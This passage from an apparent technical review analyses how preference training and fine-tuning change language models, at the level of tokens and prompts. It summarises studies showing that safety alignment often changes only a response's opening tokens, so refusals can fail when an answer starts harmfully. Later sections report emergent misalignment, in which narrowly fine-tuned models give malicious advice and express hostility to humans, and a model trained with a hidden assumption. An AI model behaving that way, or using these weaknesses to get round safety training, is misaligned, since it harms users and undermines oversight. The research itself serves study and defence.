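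Lin and colleagues see this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 after training a good chat model on only 1,000 SFT examples. The hypothesis is that a model gets its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use. Lin and colleagues also prompted pretrained models with a system prompt and three fixed example answers. In their evaluation, strong pretrained models with this prompt alone matched or beat the aligned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B.

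The token counts are weaker support than they seem. The pretrained model predicts each word given the aligned model's preceding words, so an unshifted prediction of a fact shows only that the pretrained model can supply the fact in that context. A token that may count as stylistic, such as "cannot", can also determine whether the user gets an answer.

The low share of shifted positions isn't specific to preference training. Two of the three aligned models, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, had only supervised fine-tuning, and their shares were about as low as that of Llama 2 Chat, which also had reinforcement learning from human feedback.

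*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the hypothesis lacked a precise definition and proposes one based on the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance on a task. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that access to a pretrained model makes the program much shorter. In tests on mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs of a few kilobytes could adapt pretrained models to perform well. But reaching strong performance from a pretrained model often took programs of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut this to less than a kilobyte.

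Under this definition, whether the hypothesis holds does not depend on how many tokens change. An instruction to answer in French takes only a few bytes, but it changes almost every word of the response.

### Most positions barely change under RLVR

The most detailed token-level study, *Sparse but Critical* (2026) by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, concerns RLVR. It compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on mathematics, using the trained versions' answers to AIME competition problems. It measures the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between the base and trained models' next-token distributions. JS divergence is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint, and it ranges from zero for identical distributions to about 0.69.

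More than 83 per cent of positions had near-zero divergence after training with the DAPO recipe, and more than 98 per cent did after training with SimpleRL, which uses GRPO. DAPO has no KL penalty and allows larger increases in a token's probability at each step. In a smaller model trained with DAPO, a tighter limit on these increases left more positions nearly unchanged, so the share depends partly on the training settings.

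The measurements mostly use the shortlist of likely tokens from which the model samples, which can hide small changes. If the shortlist stops once it covers 90 per cent of the probability, a token that rises from 92 to 99 per cent is the only one on the list before and after, so the measured divergence is zero. But the Qwen team got similar results with estimates of the full distributions.

Even at positions where the divergence was above 0.1, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the original model's top three over 80 per cent of the time for DAPO and over 90 per cent for SimpleRL. Average divergence was highest at the start of an answer and rose slightly again at the end, although large changes could occur anywhere in individual answers.

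The Qwen team then swapped tokens to test whether these few positions explain the better scores. They generated answers with the original model, but used the trained model's token wherever the two diverged strongly. They also did the reverse, using the original model's tokens at those points in the trained model's answers. The table counts only swaps that changed the token.

| Test and recipe | Trained model's tokens put into original model's answers | Accuracy (%) | Original model's tokens put into trained model's answers | Accuracy (%) |
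|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 (3.9% of tokens) | 8.2, rising above 25 | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5, falling below 8.3 |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2, rising above 44 | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8, falling below 8.5 |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3, rising above 14 | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7, falling below 4 |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5, rising above 33 | 181 (9.9%) | 32, falling below 4.5 |

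When two models predict the same token, it doesn't matter which one supplies it, so swapping tokens only where they differ should give one model the other's performance. The experiment shows that this takes between 13 and 280 swaps per answer. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so the improvement did not depend on a single token. Many of the original model's substitutes looked reasonable to a human reader but led the answer in the wrong direction.

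SFT of the same 32-billion-parameter model changed many more positions and raised divergence throughout the answer. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) likewise reports that models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning had lower KL divergence from their starting models, and fewer changes in token rank, than models trained with SFT.

This seems to conflict with the low shares of shifted tokens that Lin and colleagues found for SFT models, but the two studies used different measures. If a top-ranked token's probability rises from 45 to 95 per cent, Lin and colleagues count it as unshifted because it still ranks first. The JS divergence at that position is at least 0.17, which the Qwen team would class as high. The training data also differed, since Lin and colleagues studied general chat models.

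### Shallow alignment

The position of the changed tokens matters most for safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls safety alignment shallow if it changes the model's predictions mainly over the first few output tokens, just enough to start a refusal.

The researchers tested models on 330 harmful requests, and Llama 2 7B Chat began its response to 96.1 per cent of them with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To see how much such an opening alone reduces harmful output, they put it at the start of responses from pretrained models that had received no safety training.

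| Opening of the response | Harmful responses, Llama 2 7B (%) | Harmful responses, Gemma 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

A pretrained model can therefore complete a refusal when given its opening words. Safety training could produce refusals by making such openings more likely and changing little else.

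Qi, Panda and colleagues measured the KL divergence between aligned and pretrained models at each token of harmful answers written by another model. In both the Llama and Gemma pairs, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Far enough into a harmful answer, the aligned model's predictions were close to those of the pretrained one. So if an answer doesn't open with the usual refusal, the aligned model may not refuse later.

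They explain this by what the training data leave out. People who write example refusals do not begin them with part of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice recovering from one. DPO pairs can contain any text, so they could cover such cases, but only if the developer includes them.

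Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed training a model on responses that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. This increased the divergence from the pretrained model at later positions and made the safety training more robust to several kinds of attack. They also designed a fine-tuning loss that limits how much the model's predictions for the first few tokens change, to help safety training survive later fine-tuning.

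These comparisons are between a pretrained model and a finished chat model, so they don't isolate the effect of DPO from that of SFT and everything else the developers did in between.

### Why later tokens give little training signal

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, June 2026) offers an explanation based on gradients. It starts from a language model's tendency to continue a response the way it began. The rest of a refusal is easy to predict after "I cannot help", as is the rest of a harmful answer after its first sentence.

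Predictable tokens produce small gradients because the gradient of a token's log-probability contains the factor $1-p$, described earlier for SFT, where $p$ is the token's probability. An opening token with a probability of 0.1 has a factor of 0.9, while a later one with a probability of 0.99 has a factor of 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on the opening. The probabilities of later tokens hardly change, so those tokens stay predictable and their gradients are small again at the next step.

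Lyu and colleagues first prove a bound that does not depend on the training objective. If the pretrained model gives some token a probability above $1-\epsilon$ at every late position, then at the start of training

$$\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})\|<C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where the left side is the sensitivity of the next-token probabilities to the weights, and $C$ is an upper limit on how strongly the weights affect the scores. They then apply the bound to SFT and DPO and reach the same conclusion for both.

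If the argument is right, preference losses are not special in this respect. The DPO loss weights some pairs more than others, but the factors $\beta$ and $\sigma(-m)$ multiply every token in a pair equally, so they don't give the opening tokens extra weight. DPO can behave differently later in training because it also lowers the probability of dispreferred tokens. If the probability of such a token falls from 0.9 to 0.3, its factor $1-p$ grows from 0.1 to 0.7, whereas in SFT the factor shrinks as the model learns. The theorem excludes this case by limiting how far the weights move.

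The assumption of near-certainty is much stronger than the data support. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response. The average probability rose sharply after the opening, but the researchers describe values of around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the bound is $C$, so it gives no reduction.

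Suppose a refusal has five opening tokens with a probability of 0.1 each and 100 later tokens with an average probability of 0.5. The factor is then 0.9 for each opening token and averages 0.5 for the later ones, giving totals of 4.5 and 50. Each opening token has more influence than a typical later one, but the later tokens have more in total unless their gradients largely cancel. The theorem also assumes that training succeeds at the opening, and proves only that later positions change little.

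*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also predicts that gradients concentrate on early tokens under SFT, RLHF and DPO. One reason it gives is that every later prediction is conditioned on the early tokens, so the losses at later positions also backpropagate through the early positions. This would explain why the model's computations at early positions receive more gradient, but not why its predictions there change most.

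If the changes depend on predictability rather than position, they should move when the decision moves. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models that first assess the user's intent, then state whether they will comply, and then reply. The KL divergence between the models before and after this training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the stated decision and faded during the reply. This fits the gradient argument. However, one version of the reward checked only the stated decision, which could also concentrate change there.

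### DPO compared with the model it started from

*Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) isolates preference optimization by comparing a Llama 3 model trained with several rounds of DPO to the SFT model it started from. On 1,000 ordinary instructions, the KL divergence between the two models was high at the early tokens and fell as the response went on, so the pattern is not limited to refusals.

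They also trained on shortened responses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 21.5 per cent of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval before DPO and 24.9 per cent after DPO on full responses. Training on only the first half of each response gave a win rate of 25.2 per cent, and training on the first 40 per cent gave 24.9 per cent. The win rate fell to 23.5 per cent with the first third and to 21.1 per cent with the first quarter, which was no better than before training.

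The second half of the responses was thus unnecessary for this benchmark. But half of a 300-token response is 150 tokens, far more than the first few. Overall scores can also stay the same when results on different tasks change in opposite directions. When the same group trained reward models on these data, halving the responses left overall accuracy at 75.9 per cent, but accuracy on chat fell from 80.7 to 73.2 per cent and accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4 to 77.7 per cent.

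In another experiment, the DPO model generated either only the opening of each response or only the tokens where the two models differed strongly, and the SFT model generated the rest. Both mixtures achieved higher reward at a given KL divergence than blending the two models' predictions at every position. This is the closest DPO counterpart to the token swaps in RLVR, although Qi, Qiu and colleagues don't report how few tokens would be enough.

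Some of the decline in divergence might occur under any training method. Text usually becomes more predictable as a response goes on, and when both models are nearly certain of the next token, their predictions can't differ much. Measuring the same decline after SFT, or after a random change to the weights, would show how much of it is due to DPO.

There seems to be no direct comparison of token shifts under DPO and SFT. Shiromani's leverage figures cover both methods, but they do not show what share of positions each one shifts. The two mathematics studies compare SFT only with reinforcement learning. Researchers could fill this gap with the matched DPO and SFT runs suggested earlier as a test of update sparsity, provided they compared the two models at the same average KL divergence. Otherwise, the method that changed the model less could look sparser just because more positions fell below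 the threshold.

### Masking tokens in the DPO loss

Another approach is to examine which tokens DPO needs during training. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, found that 69 token types made up 55.1 per cent of all response tokens in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and 85.9 per cent of the tokens shared by the two responses in a pair. The paper prints a similar list, which consists mostly of words such as "the" and "is", punctuation marks and formatting symbols.

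The frequent tokens carry little information about which response people preferred. A separate reward model agreed with the human labels 67.8 per cent of the time when given full responses, but only 51.7 per cent of the time, close to chance, when given just the frequent tokens. Deleting the frequent tokens lowered agreement to 61.4 per cent, while deleting the same number of tokens at random lowered it to 56.7 per cent.

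The counts alone do not establish Saini and colleagues' conclusion that frequent tokens dominate the DPO score and dilute its signal. Frequent tokens are often easy to predict, so each may contribute little to the gradient, and some of their contributions cancel between the two responses.

A better test is to leave uninformative tokens out of the margin but keep them in the text that the model reads. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 49.7 to 52.8 per cent and the MT-Bench score from 8.43 to 8.53, so standard DPO doesn't seem to ignore these tokens well enough by itself.

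But masking also changes how fast each pair loses its influence. If the informative tokens contribute 1 to the margin and the frequent tokens contribute 2, the pair's weight is $\sigma(-3)=0.05$ under standard DPO and $\sigma(-1)=0.27$ with the mask. Some of the improvement may come from this larger weight.

In *SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024), the model learns its own token mask. A small added network weights each token's contribution to the reward and to a per-token KL penalty, and these weights can be zero. If ordinary DPO already concentrated on the tokens that decide a preference, such a mask should bring little benefit.

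In a GPT-2 model trained with DPO to write positive film reviews, words such as "pretty" and "weak" received large rewards, but so did scattered words with no obvious connection to sentiment. When training used the mask instead, about 80 per cent of the reward weights were zero at first. This share fell to as little as 20 per cent by the end, so training drew on more tokens over time.

The benefits varied by task. After training on helpfulness and harmlessness, a 1.4-billion-parameter model averaged 5.7 on a set of reasoning and instruction-following tests with DPO and 6.3 to 6.7 with SparsePO. With every weight set to one, SparsePO reduces to TDPO, an existing method that scored 5.3 to 5.7, so the masks probably account for the gain. The SFT model that training started from scored 7.2, higher than all three methods.

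For code, DPO solved 14.6 per cent of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, and the two SparsePO versions solved 14.2 and 14.4 per cent. The learned reward masks were much less sparse than at the start of the film review runs. Christopoulou and colleagues suggest this is because a program's correctness depends on its whole structure, which makes it hard to single out the tokens responsible.

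## Comparing behaviour prompt by prompt

Training could change a few words in every answer or rewrite the answers to a few prompts, and the share of changed tokens could be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, we have to score each prompt separately and see how unevenly the scores are distributed.

### A change score for each prompt

As before, the score $d(x)$ for a prompt $x$ is the KL divergence between the trained and reference models, and $S$ is the top tenth's share of the total:

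$$d(x)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),\qquad S=\frac{\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{top tenth}}d(x)}{\sum_{\text{all }x}d(x)}$$

In this invented example with ten prompts, the top tenth is a single prompt.

| Prompt | Response length (tokens) | KL divergence | KL divergence per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a story | 800 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| How do I pick a lock? | 30 | 1.8 | 60 |
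| Plan a week of meals | 250 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Draft a cover letter | 200 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Explain inflation | 100 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Fix this function | 150 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Summarize this article | 100 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Suggest a book | 50 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Translate this sentence | 50 | 0.1 | 2 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |

The story accounts for 60 per cent of the total divergence, mostly because it is long. The lock question has the largest share of per-token divergence, at 63 per cent. Its score of 1.8 corresponds to a rise in the chance of a refusal from 10 to 90 per cent, which any user would notice. The story's score of 6.0 could come from hundreds of slight shifts in word choice that nobody would notice. The share held by the top tenth of prompts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the score it is based on.

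Sampling can also exaggerate concentration. If we estimate each prompt's divergence from a handful of responses, some prompts reach the top tenth by luck. Choosing the top tenth with one set of responses and measuring its share with another would remove this error. As with token shifts, we would also need to compare the results with those of an SFT model with the same average divergence.

### Few studies look at separate prompts

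No published study appears to report the top-tenth share for a DPO model on a broad set of prompts. The closest studies report averages or examine other kinds of training.

*Not X, but When* (2026) compared SFT and DPO checkpoints on about 1,000 prompts, counting uses of a Mandarin "not X, but Y" writing tic. Its density rose by 0.154 per 10,000 characters in Tülu 3 and 0.124 in OLMo 2, or roughly one extra use in every 65,000 to 80,000 characters. The net increase therefore fell on few answers, but any rare phrase would look concentrated in this way, whatever the training method.

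Averages can hide changes in opposite directions. *DoubtBench* (2026) measured how much a model's accuracy changes when the prompt includes wording that expresses self-doubt. From the SFT to the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B, this effect rose by 0.47 percentage points on average, but it rose by 1.39 points when the prompt gave minimal context and fell by 0.45 points when the prompt asked for reasoning. *FlipGuard* (2024) would detect such cases by counting a "negative flip" whenever the reward on a prompt falls by more than a small constant, even if the average reward rises.

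A broad set of prompts can miss a narrow change in behaviour. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained to have a hidden assumption, which rarely showed in its answers to 1,000 real user prompts. The differences that did show were side effects of the fine-tuning. Reading the outputs can also miss a broad change. *Diff Mining* (2026) finds that fine-tuning can shift token scores even on text unrelated to the trained behaviour, when the outputs may look unchanged.

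### A tenth of the training prompts can be enough

The most striking evidence for concentration concerns the training data. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked training prompts by how much a reward model's scores differ between a model's own responses to each prompt. They sampled several responses, used the scores to calculate the probability that each response would be preferred to each of the others, and took the variance of these probabilities. If all responses have the same reward, every probability is 0.5 and the variance is zero. If half the responses have a reward 3 points higher than the other half, the variance is about 0.10, out of a maximum of 0.25.

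They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on the top tenth of UltraFeedback prompts and compared it with a model trained on the full set. (They call the labels human, but GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback.)

| Training data | AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate (%) | AlpacaEval, win rate (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| Top tenth of prompts | 34.3 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
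| All prompts | 32.5 | 36.4 | 28.8 |

This shows that 90 per cent of the data was unnecessary for these benchmarks. It does not show that the choice of prompts mattered, because Guo and colleagues did not train on a random tenth for comparison. The shorter run may also have scored higher because it stopped earlier. Both runs made two passes through their data in batches of 32, which is about 3,750 steps for 60,000 prompts and 375 for a tenth of them. Guo and colleagues evaluated the full run only every 2,000 steps, so they never tested it near step 375.

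They did make the missing comparison with halves of the data, this time using the model's own responses and labels from a reward model. These are the length-controlled win rates:

| Model and dataset | Top half (%) | Random half (%) | Bottom half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
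| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The top half of the prompts always gives the best results, but on UltraFeedback the less promising bottom half still raises Llama's win rate by 10.0 points, compared with 11.4 for the top half. This suggests that the prompts are largely interchangeable and that the gain does not come mostly from a few of them.

Guo and colleagues also offer a theorem, but the case for selecting data by preference variance rests on the experiments. The theorem bounds a prompt's gradient by a constant times the cube root of its preference variance under the current model. As stated, it can't hold for real labels at the start of DPO. The trained and reference models are then identical, so DPO's implicit rewards are all zero, every preference probability is 0.5 and the variance is zero on every prompt. The theorem would make every gradient zero, and training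 could never begin. A second version uses the reward model's variance instead and adds error terms. One of these is twice the largest gap between the implicit rewards and the reward model's, which can easily exceed the maximum variance of 0.25, so the bound may hardly depend on the prompt.

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that the value of a preference pair depends on the model and the training settings as well as the data.

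Even if a tenth of the training prompts caused all the behavioural change, that change would not be limited to a tenth of the prompts in use. The earlier similarity formula implies that one pair can affect every prompt whose gradient resembles its own. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, training on the top tenth raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by 12.8 points. Each test prompt can add at most one win, so the model must have improved on at least 12.8 per cent of them, which is more than a tenth.

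### Few rankings flip, but most margins rise

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the dispreferred one. Most preference-tuned models did so for fewer than 60 per cent of pairs. On one dataset, Zephyr 7B ranked 42 per cent of pairs correctly, whereas perfect optimization of the objective would typically have reached 99 per cent.

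They then trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's preference data and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In Pythia, at the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The reason it corrected so few suggests that the change was not confined to a few prompts, although the low figure could be read that way.

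Let $c$ be the reference model's log-probability for the dispreferred response minus that for the preferred one. A positive $c$ means that the reference model has the ranking wrong. The margin is

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}+c\right]$$

so the ranking is correct only when $m\ge\beta c$, or equivalently when the loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and $c=20$, an ordinary gap for long responses. The margin must then reach 2, which means a loss of 0.13. If training stops at a margin of 1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31 and the odds have moved towards the preferred response by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The ranking is still wrong.

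Counting only the pairs whose ranking reversed misses large changes in probability. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that margins rose and losses fell consistently throughout training, except on pairs that the model stopped ranking correctly. The reversals were concentrated in pairs that the reference model had nearly ranked correctly, but probabilities changed across many pairs.

Reversals also don't measure behaviour directly, since a model rarely writes either response in a pair word for word. In Pythia, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

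### Where the lost probability goes

As shown earlier, DPO can make both responses in a pair less likely, which shifts probability to responses outside the pair. Razin and colleagues call the drop in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement", and Ren and Sutherland study a closely related "squeezing effect".

Squeezing follows from the way a model turns scores into probabilities. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60, 25, 10 and 5 per cent, and training pushes down the last one. A gradient step of size 1 on the scores lowers that token's score by $1-0.05=0.95$ and raises each other token's score by that token's probability (0.60, 0.25 and 0.10). The new probabilities are 71, 21, 7 and 1 per cent. The most likely token gains 11 points, while the second and third lose probability even though training did not target them.

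This does not happen at the first position where the two responses in a pair differ. The preceding text is still the same for both, so the upward push on one token and the downward push on the other have effects that cancel for every other token in the vocabulary. After that position, the preceding text differs, and only the downward push acts directly on the dispreferred response's tokens.

Training also pushes up the probability of the preferred response, so that probability falls only if the two responses' gradients are similar enough to meet the inner-product condition given earlier. By the same reasoning, text that resembles the dispreferred response can also become less likely on other prompts.

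*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) shows that the effect extends to text outside the training set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct were trained with DPO on pairs of human-written answers from two question-and-answer collections. On held-out pairs, the margin rose while the human responses became less likely, whether DPO started from the original models or from copies first fine-tuned on the human responses.

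The models' own writing followed a different pattern. DPO moved it away from human responses in all four cases that started from a model fine-tuned on human text, but closer to them in three of the four that started from the original model. These averages over the held-out prompts rule out an effect limited to the training pairs, but they don't show how evenly the change was spread across prompts.

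Lowering the probability of dispreferred responses may also help DPO generalize. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) trained models on UltraFeedback and tested the effect on a separate set of prompts. Its results suggest that learning from dispreferred responses contributes to DPO's advantage over SFT.

### A bias shared by many pairs

The clearest case of change on nearly every prompt comes from an experiment with a planted bias. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) added a signature to the end of every response in UltraFeedback, with a first name that signalled a gender and an ethnicity. Sixty simulated annotators then voted on the pairs, with an average bias of about 1.0 in log-odds towards certain names. An annotator with this bias picks the favoured name 73 per cent of the time when two answers are equally good. The model used the names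 with equal probability before DPO, and gave the favoured kind of name a probability of 0.96 afterwards.

The bias grows because it favours the same name in many pairs. Differences in quality vary from prompt to prompt, but the signature is one simple feature that helps the model predict votes on all of them. The DPO objective then amplifies the bias. Under the ideal solution, a reward bonus of 1 multiplies the odds of the favoured name by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$. The odds in the experiment rose only to 24 to 1, far below this limit but well above the annotators' 2.7 to 1.

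If 0.96 is the average over prompts in this case and each prompt started at 0.5, the average rise is 0.46 and no prompt can rise by more than 0.5. The tenth of prompts that rise most can then account for at most $0.1\times0.5/0.46$, or 11 per cent, of the total rise, compared with 10 per cent if all prompts rose equally. Within each response, though, the change may affect only the name at the end.

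The design makes this outcome more likely, since a signature can appear in any answer. But length and formatting apply almost as widely, and DPO also made responses longer when Ferrara and colleagues used votes from 227 real annotators. Their remedy adds an adjustable bias term for each annotator to the margin, so that votes explained by bias have less effect on training. It removed 81 to 95 per cent of the shift in signatures and about half of the increase in length.

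### Interference between tasks

If DPO changed behaviour only on prompts like those in its training data, training for one goal should barely affect another. Sasaki and Sato report that DPO causes 11 to 35 times less interference between tasks than SFT. They trained GPT-2 on Anthropic's helpfulness data and took the direction of the update, $u_1$. They then averaged the gradient features of 100 pairs from a second task, either harmlessness or UltraFeedback, to get $V_2$. They measured interference as the inner product $\langle u_1,V_2\rangle$.

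| Second task and model | Interference, SFT | Interference, DPO | Ratio | Overlap of largest entries, SFT (%) | Overlap of largest entries, DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-2 Small | 9.12 | 0.258 | 35 | 54.9 | 18.9 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-2 Medium | 3.22 | 0.191 | 17 | 49.3 | 11.4 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-2 Small | 21.2 | 1.91 | 11 | 68.4 | 25.2 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-2 Medium | 19.8 | 0.852 | 23 | 60.5 | 17.7 |

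The update direction has length one, but Sasaki and Sato don't mention normalizing $V_2$, so the factor $\beta$ distorts this comparison, as it did the count of near-zero entries. If $\beta$ was 0.1, that alone makes DPO's interference ten times smaller. After removing that factor, the ratios are 3.5, 1.7, 1.1 and 2.3.

The inner product also doesn't measure responses or harm. A positive value means that training on the first task makes the model fit the second better, so SFT's high figures may partly reflect useful transfer, such as learning to write in the style of a chat assistant. And because $V_2$ is an average, effects of +5 and −5 on two prompts would cancel out and count as no interference.

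The last two columns avoid the problem of scale. They show how much the largest 1 per cent of entries in each task's average gradient overlap between tasks, calculated as the number of entries in both lists divided by the number in either. DPO's overlap is much lower than SFT's, which is better evidence that its tasks rely on different weights. But two random lists would overlap by only about 0.5 per cent, so even DPO's lowest figure is more than 20 times the chance level.

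Merging is a more direct test. Sasaki and Sato trained one copy of GPT-2 Medium on each of two tasks, added both updates to the original weights, and compared the result with each single-task model.

| Tasks merged | Loss in score, SFT | Loss in score, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.110 and 0.102 | 0.027 and 0.026 |
| Helpfulness and UltraFeedback | 0.096 and 0.030 | 0.036 and 0.014 |

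SFT loses two to four times as much as DPO. DPO's advantage is real, but this ratio is much smaller than the ratios for interference. Sasaki and Sato do not report how large the updates were, and smaller updates would interfere with each other less under any loss function.

In a larger model, changing the weights in separate directions did not guarantee separate changes in behaviour. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO once for helpfulness and once for verbosity. The two updates were nearly at right angles in most layers, as expected for any two unrelated vectors with millions of entries. When Erdogan kept the helpfulness update at full strength and added up to five times the verbosity update, helpfulness collapsed at some settings. Updates from a version of DPO that keeps the model's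 outputs linear in the update combined more smoothly, so the instability probably came from the network's nonlinearity.

### Narrow data and broad misalignment

A narrow training set does not determine how broadly a model changes. Suppose every training example answers a request for code with insecure code. A model could learn a narrow rule, to write insecure code, or a general one, to give harmful answers. Both rules fit the data equally well because every example involves code. If training tended to produce narrow rules, the model's behaviour on other topics should stay the same.

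Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad code did not concentrate behavioural change on a few prompts. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the model gave malicious advice and expressed hostility to humans in response to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect was small with 500 different training examples and strong with 6,000.

Nearly all the evidence comes from SFT, often with LoRA, so it tests which solutions fine-tuning tends to reach in general, not with DPO in particular. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a direct comparison by Soligo and colleagues, who found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate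 schedules, hoping some would lead to a narrower solution. No schedule gave clearly better answers on other topics at an equal or lower training loss.

Stopping training early may work better. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually learned the target task first and became misaligned later, so in most cases an earlier checkpoint avoided the misalignment while retaining over 90 per cent of task performance. The two results are compatible, because the earlier checkpoint has a higher training loss. The model may reach a narrow solution early and move past it with further training.

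These studies also contain the per-prompt measurements that DPO research lacks. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) scored the harmfulness of answers to 822 real user prompts after narrow fine-tuning. Misalignment spread well beyond the training topic, but unevenly. Answers tended to be more harmful when the prompt's activations in the original model were closer to those of the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73. The researchers calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which probably makes it stronger than it would be for single prompts.

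How broad the behavioural change appears depends on which prompts one tests. Li and colleagues began with 2,000 prompts and kept only the 822 that a model instructed to be evil had answered harmfully. The other 59 per cent may have no obvious harmful answer, so harmfulness scores would look more concentrated across all 2,000 prompts than across the 822. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that simply lengthening the test prompts substantially shifts the measured rate of misalignment.

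The breadth of the change also depends on whether one measures probabilities or answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. On prompts from other topics, 27 to 35 per cent of their answers were misaligned. But when the same models scored 50 fixed pairs of answers, the misaligned answer had become more probable relative to the aligned one in 149 of 150 comparisons. These pairs came from the medical model's outputs, which favours a positive result. Each model also shifted towards the misaligned answer on nine of ten further pairs. As with ranking reversals under DPO, probabilities shifted on almost every prompt, but the answers changed on only some of them.

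Different narrow datasets may lead to much the same general solution. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* found relatively high similarity between the weight updates from several harmful datasets, and *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reproduced broad misalignment by adding a direction taken from one narrowly trained model. But Li and colleagues found that the similarity does not extend to every pair of datasets. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the activation directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. They also found that rewriting training examples from advice into code, or the reverse, without changing their content cut misalignment by about half on average.

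Limited evidence suggests that preference losses may spread harm less readily than SFT. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), an attempt to misalign models with DPO weakened their refusals but did not make them give unsafe answers. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) added a DPO term to ordinary fine-tuning, with misaligned answers as the dispreferred responses. This kept the model aligned, while attempts to do this with SFT alone failed. The dispreferred responses may explain the difference because they can rule out the general solution directly, whereas SFT on narrow data does not show the model what to avoid elsewhere.

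## How easily the changes are undone

Researchers often call safety training "shallow". The word can mean that training changed the weights very little, that it acted along a few directions, that it altered only the first tokens of a response, or that the result is easy to reverse. The first three describe where a change is, which does not determine how easily it can be reversed.

### Why a concentrated change can last

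The linear formula used earlier for new prompts also applies to later training. Let $g$ be the gradient of the log-odds that a model refuses a harmful request. If later training changes the weights by $\delta$, those log-odds change by about $\langle g,\delta\rangle$.

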